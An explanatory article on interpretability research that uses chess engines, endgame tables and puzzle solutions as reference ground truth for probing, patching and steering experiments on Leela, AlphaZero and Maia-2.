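# Using a stronger reference system as ground truth when interpreting another model's reasoning

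## What a reference system is and what it can check

Interpretability researchers study how AI models arrive at their outputs. If they claim that a model plans ahead, or works through a proof step by step, they need some way to test the claim. One way is to judge the model against a reference system, which is an outside system that gives better answers on the task than the model does and whose answers the researchers treat as correct. It could be a chess engine, a solver, a table of perfect play, or a program that checks proofs. Much of the work uses chess, where strong reference systems are free and a position can be described in a few sentences.

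*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a position in which White can force checkmate in two moves. White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn can capture it. Black must capture because the white queen covers g8, where the king would otherwise escape. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. This sequence is the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides, and any chess engine finds it almost at once.

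Suppose that a model, shown this position, also chooses knight to g6. We can ask whether the move is right and, if the model wrote out its reasons, whether each step follows from the ones before. We can also ask whether its activations, the numbers that pass through its layers between input and output, contain the rest of the line, in particular the rook's move to h4, and whether that content caused the model to choose the knight move or went unused. The engine can answer the first two questions without access to the model's internals. The other two require both the engine and that access.

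An engine can check whether a model's move is correct. Even this check needs some care, because when two moves both win, the model's move can differ from the engine's first choice and be just as correct.

Written reasons can also be checked for validity, meaning whether each step follows from what came before. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied outputs only moves, but a language model might name knight to g6 and add an explanation. If the explanation included the remark that Black could decline the knight by playing the king to g8, a list of legal moves would be enough to show that the remark is false, even though the move is correct. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a written trace valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. It recommends mechanical checks wherever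 the domain allows them, such as recomputing arithmetic, running a proof checker or replaying an AI agent's tool calls. Where they aren't possible, it accepts grading against a rubric as weaker evidence. A remark like "White's attack looks dangerous" would need a rubric, because the rules of chess don't determine whether it is true.

A model can arrive at the same correct move through very different computations. Lichess, a free chess site, publishes its tactics puzzles with solutions and with difficulty ratings that depend on how often players solve them. In the copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, one puzzle tagged "mate in two" is rated 1,538 and another is rated 404, close to the bottom of the scale. The easier one is a queen sacrifice on the back rank, a pattern that many beginners recognise on sight. A network might also match the pattern without representing the second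 move in its activations, and its answer would still pass the engine's check.

A researcher has to read the activations to find out whether they contain the line, and the reference only supplies what to look for. The engine's line ends with a rook on h4, so the researcher looks for h4. This works best when there is only one thing to look for. In AXRP's *38.3* (2024), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Jenner explains that his team kept only puzzles with one "ground truth" future move, since otherwise they would not have known which move to search for. The method is also less reliable when the model gets the position wrong. A network that chooses a losing move may have followed a different line, and the engine's principal variation doesn't show which one. Jenner and colleagues dropped those puzzles for this reason.

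To show that the line caused the move, researchers have to intervene on the network's activations and see whether the move changes. Jenner and colleagues ran experiments of this kind and concluded that the network uses future moves in some positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports traces of board states up to seven moves ahead.

The causal question is one case of faithfulness, which is whether an account of the reasoning, the model's own or a researcher's, matches what the model actually relied on. An account can be valid without being faithful, or the reverse. A language model might produce knight to g6 because the position resembles a puzzle in its training data, and then write out the three-move line without an error, which is valid but unfaithful. If its choice really depends on the false step about g8, the written reasoning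 is faithful but invalid. Nwadike and colleagues describe a test that needs no access to activations, in which a researcher alters a written step that should matter and checks whether the answer changes. The test shows whether the answer depends on the text, but not what happens inside a single pass through the network. For many leading models, outsiders can do no better, because the developers do not release the weights.

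### Exact and fallible references

All of this assumes the reference is right. An exact reference cannot be wrong on the question it answers, barring bugs. Tables of perfect play give the outcome of every chess position with up to seven pieces. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules of its logic. For tasks with a known algorithm, such as tracking where the chess pieces stand after a list of moves, a short program can run the algorithm and produce the right answer along with every intermediate value.

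An exact reference program gives the correct answer and its own steps for reaching it, but the model may use different steps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would add the numbers and carry, but the network had learned a strategy based on the Fourier transform, a way of breaking signals into waves. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. A calculator could have confirmed that the network's sums were correct, but not shown how the network computed them.

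A fallible reference is usually better than the model but sometimes wrong. Chess engines are fallible references in most positions because they cannot search to the end of the game, so their evaluations depend on how far ahead they search. Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, lost a cup final in 2019 after blundering in a position that the seven-piece tables list as a draw. In a later game, it evaluated its advantage at more than five pawns for over a hundred moves, but its opponent had a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break, and the game ended in a draw.

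On the mate in two, though, the same engine is practically exact, because it can check every legal reply to knight to g6 and confirm that checkmate follows. So how reliable a reference is depends on the question it is used to answer.

A reference can be useful even if it is better than the model at very little. A table of perfect chess endgame play is useless for positions with eight pieces, and a proof checker can verify a finished proof without being able to find one. Other references solve the same problem as the model and are stronger only because they search for longer, as the two best-known chess engines illustrate.

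### Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero

Stockfish is a free, open-source engine with two main parts. An evaluation function gives a position a value, and as the Stockfish blog explains, a method called alpha-beta search then uses these values. The search works through possible sequences of moves and skips branches that cannot affect the result. Since 2020 the evaluation has come from a small, fast neural network. The engine reports its verdict in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, convert it into an estimated chance of winning with a standard formula:

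win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn comes out at about 59 percent.

Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish 16 as an "oracle" to label positions from 10 million human games, giving it 50 milliseconds for each legal move. In their tournament, this version earned an Elo rating of 2711, on a scale where a 200-point lead means scoring roughly three points out of four. The same program reached 2935 when it had 1.5 seconds for the whole position, which is about the same total time. The weaker setting produced a separate value for every legal move, which the researchers wanted for training. Giving each move more time would have added heavily to the computing time, which was already about 8,864 days for 15.3 billion evaluations.

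Their labels also show how a reference can mislead even in a position as simple as a forced mate. Stockfish gives no centipawn score when it detects one, so Ruoss and colleagues set every forced mate to 100 percent, regardless of length, and broke ties arbitrarily. When several moves lead to mate, a model that picks the quickest can be marked wrong because the label is a slower one.

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, began in 2018 as a volunteer project modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program. The name can refer to either a neural network or the complete engine built around it. The network takes in a board and returns, in a single pass, a probability for each legal move (the policy) and an estimate of the result (the value). The engine adds Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and picks a move from the accumulated results. The search uses the policy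 to guide which continuations to follow and the value to judge where they lead.

Leela is much stronger with search than without it. Ruoss and colleagues measured a rating of 2292 for its policy alone and 2858 with 400 simulations per move. The full engine could therefore serve as a reference for its own network, although its search only applies that same network's evaluations of positions many more times.

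Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search, because the search looks ahead by construction and finding look-ahead in the full engine would not be a discovery. Their version of the network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It handles each of the 64 squares much as a language model handles a word, so every square has its own activations at every layer. The final score of a move depends only on the activations at the move's start and end squares, so it makes sense to ask what the network stores on a particular square, such as h4.

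They put this network's Lichess rating at over 2600, which differs from 2292 because the two ratings come from different pools of opponents. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, for example, scored 2299 against bots and 2895 against people. Ratings are weak evidence that the reference is stronger than the model unless both come from the same pool.

Stockfish and Leela are not independent of each other. The Stockfish team wrote in its 2026 announcement of version 19 that it had rescored hundreds of billions of training positions with a strong Leela network. When the two engines agree on a subtle positional judgment, part of that agreement may come from this training data. This hardly matters for a mate in two, since the search can confirm the mate from the rules.

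### Probes, patching, the logit lens and steering

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read a stated property from a model's activations. For the mate in two, the property could be the square where White's second move lands. The training examples are other puzzles, with the right square for each taken from its principal variation, and the test is whether the probe outputs h4 when given the activations for this position. If it does, the information can be read from the activations, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. The probe might also compute the move itself from whatever information about the board the activations preserve. Jenner and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the probe simple and by training the same kind of probe on a copy of the network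 with random weights. If that probe had done equally well, the result would not have been evidence of what the network learned.

Activation patching tests whether particular activations cause the network to prefer a move. The researcher uses a corrupted copy of the board that differs from the original in one small detail, here on the square h6, chosen so that the network's preferred move changes. The researcher runs the network on both boards, then runs it on the original again while replacing the activations of a single square at a single layer with those from the corrupted run. The researcher then measures how much this replacement lowers the log odds of the correct move, knight to g6. The log odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the network gives to that move. A drop of 2 would take that probability from 50 percent to about 12 percent.

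In this position, the effect was largest on h6 in an early layer, on h4 in a middle layer and on g6 in a late layer. Large effects on h6 and g6 are expected, because the boards differ on h6 and the knight lands on g6. Nothing happens on h4 until the rook arrives two half-moves later. Patching in this direction shows that information was necessary for the output. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a tutorial on these experiments, explains that copying activations from the original run into the corrupted one tests whether the information was sufficient.

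The logit lens passes a middle layer's activations through the model's output stage to show what the model would output if it stopped there. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described it for GPT language models in 2020. On the mate in two, it would show the layer at which knight to g6 overtakes more natural-looking moves. A late rise would fit the idea that the network needs several layers to find the sacrifice, but it would not show what those layers compute. The output stage scores only White's immediate move, so the lens cannot show rook to h4 as a follow-up. It can also miss information that a middle layer holds in a different form, because training fitted the output stage to the last layer.

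Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, to test what that direction does. A researcher could average the activations on h4 over many puzzles in which White's second move lands there, do the same for puzzles in which it does not, and take the difference as a candidate direction for "White will move here next". If subtracting this direction in the mate in two made the network abandon the knight sacrifice, that would support the label. The evidence would be weak without a control, because a large enough change in almost any direction can make the network miss a difficult move. Subtracting a random direction of the same length should disrupt the network's play much less, and subtracting the candidate direction should not impair its play in positions where h4 has no part in the best line.

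## Using a chess engine to label what a network represents

The probe for the mate in two outputs a square, and its labels come from principal variations. Chess players also describe positions in broader terms, such as how safe a king is or how much room the pieces have. To test whether a network represents king safety, a researcher needs king safety scores for many thousands of positions, far more than people could score by hand. Older chess engines can supply these scores. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that Stockfish, up to version 11, evaluated the position at the end of each line of search with a function its programmers had written by hand from chess concepts.

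*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used Stockfish 8 to label what AlphaZero's network represents, studying the network without its search. AlphaZero is self-taught, so any human concept in its network could not have come from human games.

AlphaZero with its search is stronger than Stockfish 8, so Stockfish 8 is a poor reference for checking AlphaZero's moves. It is an exact reference for its own king-safety score, because that score is defined as the output of Stockfish 8's king-safety function. The score can still be wrong about how safe the king really is.

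### From a king-safety score to a probe

The team drew 100,000 games at random from an archive of human games and removed duplicate positions. They sampled 100,000 positions to train each probe and 30,000 more to test it. Stockfish 8 then scored every position. Its king-safety score depends on the number and type of pieces attacking the squares around a king, and on the pawns that shelter it. The label is White's score minus Black's.

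Next, the team ran the network on each position and recorded its activations. The network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each, or 256 for every square of the board. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. Training finds the weights *w* and the constant that minimise

(1/N) Σ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ (Σ |wᵢ| + |b|)

where zₙ stands for the activations in position *n*, cₙ for Stockfish's score and N for the number of positions. The first part is the average squared error. The second part is a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero and so makes the probe sparse. The team chose its strength, λ, on a separate set of positions. Without the penalty, a probe with this many weights could fit accidents of its training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a sufficiently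 expressive probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

The score on the test positions is

r² = 1 − Σ (cₙ − ĉₙ)² / Σ (cₙ − c̄)²

where ĉₙ is the probe's estimate and c̄ the average label. A probe that always outputs the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a side is in check, the team used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0.

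A probe's high score alone does not show that the network learned anything about king safety. The board completely determines Stockfish's score, so the input already contains the information, and the layers can only make it easier for a linear probe to read. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an image, which holds the same information after encryption but is much harder to read. They therefore trained the same probes on the raw board input. If a probe does as well on the input as on layer 10, the network's computation has not improved the probe's score. They also probed the untrained network, as Jenner and colleagues did, because even random layers spread a position over more numbers, which can make a concept easier to fit.

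Finally, they replaced the concept with random numbers, and the probes scored zero everywhere. In chess, this control rules out little except a fault in the procedure, because no probe can predict a fresh random number for a position it has never seen. The control is more informative in language research, where researchers give each word a random label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. Words from training can reappear in the test, so a probe that had only memorised words would score well on the random labels too.

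### What the probes found in AlphaZero

The team repeated the procedure for 93 scores from Stockfish 8 and 116 concepts they programmed themselves, such as whether one side can capture the other's queen. They trained a separate probe for each layer and for many training snapshots, so they could plot where in the network and when in training each concept became readable.

Probes predicted Stockfish's total score poorly for roughly the first 16,000 of a million training steps. By 64,000 steps, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers. Probes for many other concepts also scored low until about 32,000 steps, after which their scores rose steeply with depth and levelled off around layer 10. In the journal version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) conclude that the network has finished computing these concepts by that layer, and that later layers either select moves or compute something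 not on the list of concepts. A second training run gave similar results.

Some concepts departed from this pattern. Probe scores for mate threats, where the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn, kept rising throughout the network. Detecting these threats requires looking one move ahead. Stockfish's threats score, which covers attacks on pieces, was easiest to read in the early layers and much harder later. The network may have used the information and then dropped it, or the later layers may hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The probes never scored much above zero for several pawn concepts. These low scores are hard to interpret because the sparsity penalty works against concepts that depend on many pieces at once, and there are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece.

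These results don't connect the concepts to the network's behaviour. As a first step towards that, the team predicted the network's evaluation of each position from six of Stockfish's scores. Material mattered early in training, while the weights on king safety, mobility and threats grew substantially only from about 32,000 steps. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, looked at games between snapshots of the network. He thought the main difference between the versions at 32,000 and 64,000 steps was their understanding of king safety in unbalanced positions. The similar timing suggests a connection, but he also found the later version somewhat stronger in every respect, so many things were changing at once.

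### Where the probe and Stockfish disagreed

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network made its largest errors. This was the first combination of concept, layer and snapshot they tried. They looked at the largest 0.05 percent of squared errors, or about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe's estimate was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 Black's queen could be taken.

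Such positions arise halfway through an exchange of queens. Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White is about to recapture. Black is a queen ahead, worth about nine pawns, but the material will be level one move later. The score that supplied the labels is static: it evaluates the pieces where they stand and plays no moves. One of its terms gives a bonus for attacks on undefended pieces, but the material term still counts the queen that White is about to capture in full. This does little harm in a real game, because Stockfish searches deeper during a series of captures, so the static function doesn't need to account for the recapture.

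In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues hypothesize that AlphaZero's network has to account for recaptures itself because the search can stop in the middle of an exchange. The direction of the errors fits this explanation. The network's activations seem to reflect the coming capture, and a probe trained on them scored White higher than the labels did.

These 12 estimates are among the probe's worst errors when measured against the labels, but they are probably closer than the labels to the truth about who stands better. Stockfish would have found the captures if it had searched, so the fault lay in using its evaluation without its search. Searching before labelling would have corrected the total score, but a searched score reflects positions several moves later, so it can't be split into king safety, mobility and the other terms for the position on the board.

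The researchers could recognise this error because the outliers shared an obvious feature. A fault in the king-safety score would be harder to spot, since strong players and engines disagree about king safety. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) cites earlier work which found that Stockfish's neural network evaluates king safety differently from the hand-written function. The Stockfish project removed the hand-written function in 2023, so researchers who want named scores have to use an old version.

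### Readable concepts and important ones

Pálsson and Björnsson used the neural network in Stockfish 15.1 to ask whether a high probe score shows that a concept matters to a network. For each of six concepts, they trained a copy of the network on the data with every position that showed the concept removed. Each copy then played 9,000 games against a network trained on all the data, and they measured the concept's importance by how much Elo the copy lost.

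| Concept missing from the training data | Loss in Elo |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The margins of error are between 3 and 4 points, so the dark-square pawns, which the researchers invented as an irrelevant concept, made no detectable difference. Probe accuracy was highest for the queen and lowest for these pawns. Across all six concepts, the accuracy of a linear probe correlated with the loss in Elo at 0.69. But accuracy was almost the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although the bishop pair was worth twice as much.

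A better guide to importance was how far probe accuracy fell in the copy trained without the concept. This drop correlated with the loss in Elo at 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for small neural network probes. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network did not help. That control shows whether training made a concept easier to read, not whether the network relies on it. However, six concepts are few for a correlation, and removing every position with a bishop pair also removes whatever else those positions have in common.

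Research outside chess has found clear cases where probes can read information that a network does not use, and others where a network uses information that probes can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision models that count objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations for the objects, but patching those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a probe that separates true from false statements in a language model. The features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily those that drove the model's behaviour.

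McGrath and colleagues explained that it is difficult to test a chess concept causally because a researcher often can't edit the board to change that concept alone. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Editing the network's activations avoids this problem but may push the network into states that never occur in normal play.

### A network that imitates weaker players

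*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, November 2026) varied how well a network played without changing its weights. The network, Maia-2, is a transformer that predicts the move a human of a given rating would make, including mistakes. Because the rating is an input, the researchers could keep the position the same and change only the rating, from below 1100 to 2000 or more. They selected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting but switches to the engine's best move at some higher one.

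Such a blunder may occur because the low setting removes knowledge from the activations, or because the knowledge remains but has less influence on the move. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers trained probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts, most of which concern whether a piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders. A program computes each label from the board by fixed rules that involve no judgment about who stands better, which avoids the problem with Stockfish's total score. The researchers needed Stockfish only to assess the moves.

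Average probe accuracy was about 96 percent and hardly varied with the rating. Probes trained at the highest rating setting still reached about 93 percent at the lowest. Maia-2's design could help explain this consistency. Its first stage extracts board features before the rating is introduced, so much of the concept information could pass through unchanged whether or not the later stages use it.

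Retraining only the network's final layer gave stronger evidence. This layer turns activations into scores for moves and contains 8.2 percent of the network's parameters. For each of 71 concepts, the researchers retrained it on positions in which the best move deals with the concept, for example by moving an attacked piece to safety. On new positions of the same kind, the network chose the best move 82.8 percent of the time at rating settings below 1200, up from 14.4 percent before retraining. The figure was still 80.0 percent when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating setting. A linear layer can only reweight what the activations already contain, so the information needed for better moves was also available at the low settings.

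The selection of positions made the task easier, though. Each retrained layer was trained and tested only on positions where its own concept was decisive, so it did not have to determine which threat mattered most. On positions where other concepts were decisive, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original at all but the lowest ratings. The experiment therefore shows that the information is available, but not what normally keeps Maia-2 from using it.

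Jiao and colleagues also steered the network by strengthening features associated with the relevant concept. This raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings to 42.7 percent, compared with 16.3 percent for randomly chosen features. But probe accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so the concepts were about as readable as before.

Stockfish 8's named scores can also guide this kind of intervention. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used these scores to measure what each layer of Leela's network favours, and found that late layers increasingly favour safety over aggression. They then steered against this bias in puzzles where a middle layer had the solution but the final output did not. With steering, the network solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles, which is evidence that the bias affects its moves.

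### Deeper layers and concepts without names

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) traces human concepts into the deeper layers of the largest transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained. Experts, rather than an engine, supplied the labels for six strategic ideas, such as control of the centre. Probes detected these ideas with up to 85 percent accuracy in early layers, but by layer 15 of 18 accuracy had fallen to between 50 and 65 percent, where 50 percent is chance for a yes-or-no question.

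Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers, which make the network play well, drift towards "alien representations". But probe accuracy can also fall when the information is still present in a form that a simple probe reads poorly. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a small network to compress chess positions and then reconstruct them. As training went on, a linear probe on its narrowest layer became worse at telling whether White had a queen, even though the reconstructed positions showed that the layer still carried this information. A probe with a small neural network of its own measured this more accurately. Lomasov and colleagues also tried a neural probe, which scored lower than their simpler ones, but such probes need a lot of data and their main dataset had only 1,500 positions.

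Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings don't help. Probes trained on ordinary chess became less accurate. For knight outposts, which are secure advanced squares for a knight, accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. But part of the drop may come from the probes' own training on ordinary chess, and there were only 40 Chess960 positions for each concept.

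In AlphaZero, most probe scores stop rising around layer 10, and half of the network lies beyond that point. A probe can only look for something that already has a label. Stockfish 8's scores fall under 13 main headings, from material to space, all of which people had already thought of. If a network judged the king's position by some other quantity, a probe for king safety might get a middling score, which would not show what that quantity was. This limitation is one reason *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searches the network for concepts that people did not know.

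McGrath and colleagues took a first step towards interpreting the network without labels. They broke each layer's activations into 36 factors and looked at where on the board each factor was active. Some factors in the early layers were easy to recognise, such as one that marks the squares a player's pieces can reach along diagonals. The researchers could not explain most of the factors in the later layers.

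## Testing whether a chess network looks ahead

Unlike king safety and mobility, which describe the current position, look-ahead concerns future moves, so a researcher looking for it in a network needs a reference sequence of moves instead of a score. Jenner and colleagues used the solutions to chess puzzles as these sequences in their 2024 experiment.

Jenner and colleagues used "look-ahead" in a fairly modest sense. A network looks ahead if it represents particular moves that it is likely to make later and those representations affect the move it chooses now. Search also involves comparing several lines. In the online post that announced the results, they describe a network that follows one promising line and falls back on a safe-looking move if that line turns out badly. Such a network would look ahead without searching. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner said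 that the experiments leave open how the network might use a future move. It could start from an attractive checkmate and work back to the move that prepares it, or start from candidate moves and evaluate what follows each one.

The team counts each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move to h4 in the mate in two is the third move.

### A weaker network as a filter

The team began with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, which Lichess selects using computer analysis so that only one move keeps the advantage at each of the player's turns. The first results on tactics puzzles were noisy and the effects were often small, probably because a network can solve many of these puzzles by matching patterns. The team therefore ran the puzzles through a smaller network, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million, and removed any puzzle in which it gave more than 10 percent probability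 to one of the player's moves in the solution. Effects that had appeared in some of the puzzles then appeared much more reliably.

Leela also had to assign at least 50 percent probability to each of the player's moves in the line, and Little Demon 2 had to assign at least 50 percent to the opponent's reply. The condition on the reply meant there was usually one clear third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5 percent of the original set.

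Little Demon 2 is useful for identifying easy puzzles, though not as a source of correct answers. Removing these leaves puzzles that depend on whatever the larger network does that the smaller one can't. Lichess's difficulty ratings could have served a similar purpose, but they measure what people find hard, and other domains may have no such ratings.

The smaller network also helped to choose the altered boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept a candidate only if the change brought Leela's probability for the correct move below 10 percent while lowering the smaller network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. An extra enemy pawn attacking the landing square, for example, often spoils the move, but the program would reject that board if the pawn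 also lowered the smaller network's log odds too far. From the remaining candidates, it chose the board that changed the smaller network's output least. Patching with randomly chosen positions instead made many parts of Leela seem important, which did little to locate the interesting ones.

The researchers set the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on any interpretability results. Tuning a filter with this many settings on those results could have produced the finding artificially. Leela normally receives the last eight positions of the game, but an altered board has no history, so they also fine-tuned the network to play equally well from the current position alone.

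### Where the third move shows up

Across the whole set, patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50 percent down to 13 percent. For comparison, the team took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares that remained after excluding the third move's target, the first move's target and the altered square. These maxima averaged only 0.55. The comparison is strict because the reference line fixed the third move's square before the experiment, while the team picked the comparison square afterwards for having the largest effect.

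The second move's square did not stand out in the same way, and the researchers aren't sure why. The opponent's replies in this set may be too obvious to matter, or hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse.

Information passes between squares through attention heads. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, which control how much one square receives from another. Leela's network has 360 heads. When the team patched them one at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, its largest weight was for information moving from the third move's square to the first move's square. In the mate in two, those squares are h4 and g6.

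Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, so removing just one is unlikely to have this effect through general damage. In most puzzles, the log odds fell much less, so this weight is probably one of several routes the network uses.

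Other heads have weights that follow the legal moves of a particular piece. The team found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks by inspecting examples. They suspected the network uses these heads partly to work out what a piece would do after its next move. To test this, they used puzzles with lines longer than three moves and looked at the heads for the piece that makes the third move. They blocked these heads from carrying information out of the piece's target square, except back to the square it came from, so the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

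The team modelled their probe on L12H12. It takes the square *t* where the first move lands, which the network's output already reveals, and gives every square *y* on the board a score:

score(*y*) = (*U* h_y) · (*V* h_t) + *c*

Here h_y and h_t are the activations on the two squares, and training finds the matrices *U* and *V* and the constant *c*. The probe predicts that the third move lands on the square with the highest score. After layer 12, this prediction was right in 92 percent of test puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a copy of the network with random weights. Random guessing among 64 squares would give under 2 percent, so a little of the answer can probably be read from the arrangement of the pieces, but most of it depends on what the network learned. Accuracy as high as 92 percent is possible because the filter removed the puzzles in which the third move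 is hard to predict.

Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would have been suggestive but hard to interpret. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often hurts the network's play, but random changes can hurt it just as much. The team also had no experiment in which adding a direction made the network switch to a move the team chose. The patching and attention experiments do establish causes, but they need an argument to connect those causes with look-ahead.

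Jenner said that the effects tend to be large where they appear, often taking a move from 50 or 60 percent down to about 10, but that some puzzles showed no effect even after all the filtering. The team looked at some of these by hand and could explain them away, though he said this perhaps shouldn't convince readers.

### Solved puzzles, sacrifices and patterns

Jenner and colleagues kept one puzzle in forty, so their results can show that look-ahead occurs, but not how often. They acknowledge this by calling their result an existence proof. In their post, they report that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that a lot of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. They also dropped every puzzle that Leela got wrong, so their results don't show whether look-ahead fails in those cases or works but goes unused.

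The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the first and second moves land on the same square, from 47 to 83 percent. This usually happens because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it, as with the knight on g6. In puzzles where the two squares differ, the effects were weaker. Most kept the same pattern, but the result for L12H12 did not. In those puzzles, setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero did more damage than removing the link from the third move to the first, so the evidence for L12H12 applies mainly to sacrifices.

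A commenter on the post raised a more basic objection, that Leela might only recognise patterns that span several moves. A network could learn that knight to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a queen covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it could learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would hurt its play too. In the commenter's view, the experiments can't distinguish this from look-ahead even in principle. The difference would appear only with combinations the network had never seen, where only a general procedure would still work.

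Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary. A network might have learned a pattern that covers only these exact squares, or also their mirror image, or any pawn that can't really protect a square because it is needed elsewhere, and so on up to a fully general algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle. His main evidence that it is more than a store of separate patterns was that the same attention heads function similarly in a broad range of positions.

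The critic later tested the network on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move. Composed problems look unlike positions from real games, so stored patterns should help less. Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of them. However, its value output gave White only about a 40 percent chance of winning in the problems it solved, compared with about 30 percent in the others, whereas a player who had seen the mate would be sure of winning. Longer mates were also no harder for Leela than short ones, although they are harder for a player who calculates. Jenner answered that these problems may be so difficult that Leela often picks the right first move without having found the reason for it. His team had used the weaker network to avoid that situation. The critic conceded that the results would also fit a network that relies mainly on pattern recognition and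 occasionally looks ahead.

### Longer lines and second options

Cruz extended the experiments in 2025 and sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. The mate in two belongs to set 112, where the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In set 123, all three squares differ. L12H12 mattered most in set 112, especially when the line ended in checkmate. In set 123, patching any single head had little effect. This agrees with the weaker results that Jenner and colleagues found outside sacrifices, and suggests that the network uses different parts for different kinds of tactics.

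Cruz claims that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' turns, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth. The evidence is weaker for later moves. In a set of about 2,200 puzzles with seven-move lines, a probe predicted the seventh move's square with low accuracy, though better than on a network with random weights. Patching the fifth move's square had a noticeable effect in most sets of five-move puzzles. The effect was strongest when two moves in the line each captured a piece that had just moved, as in two sacrifices in a row, and it almost disappeared when the fifth move itself captured the piece that had just moved.

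The head L12H12 seems to respond to the same arrangements of squares whether they occur at moves one to three or at moves three to five. Cruz thinks this suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances ahead. A second head, L12H17, seems to have a similar function in longer lines, mostly those that do not end in checkmate.

Both studies also looked for signs that the network considers more than one line of play. Jenner told Filan about an informal test on a few positions where either of two first moves starts a checkmate sequence. The network's evaluation stayed high when the team interfered with one of these moves but dropped when they interfered with both, as if the network needed only one of the two to work. They never turned this into a proper experiment because they had no easy way to find many such positions.

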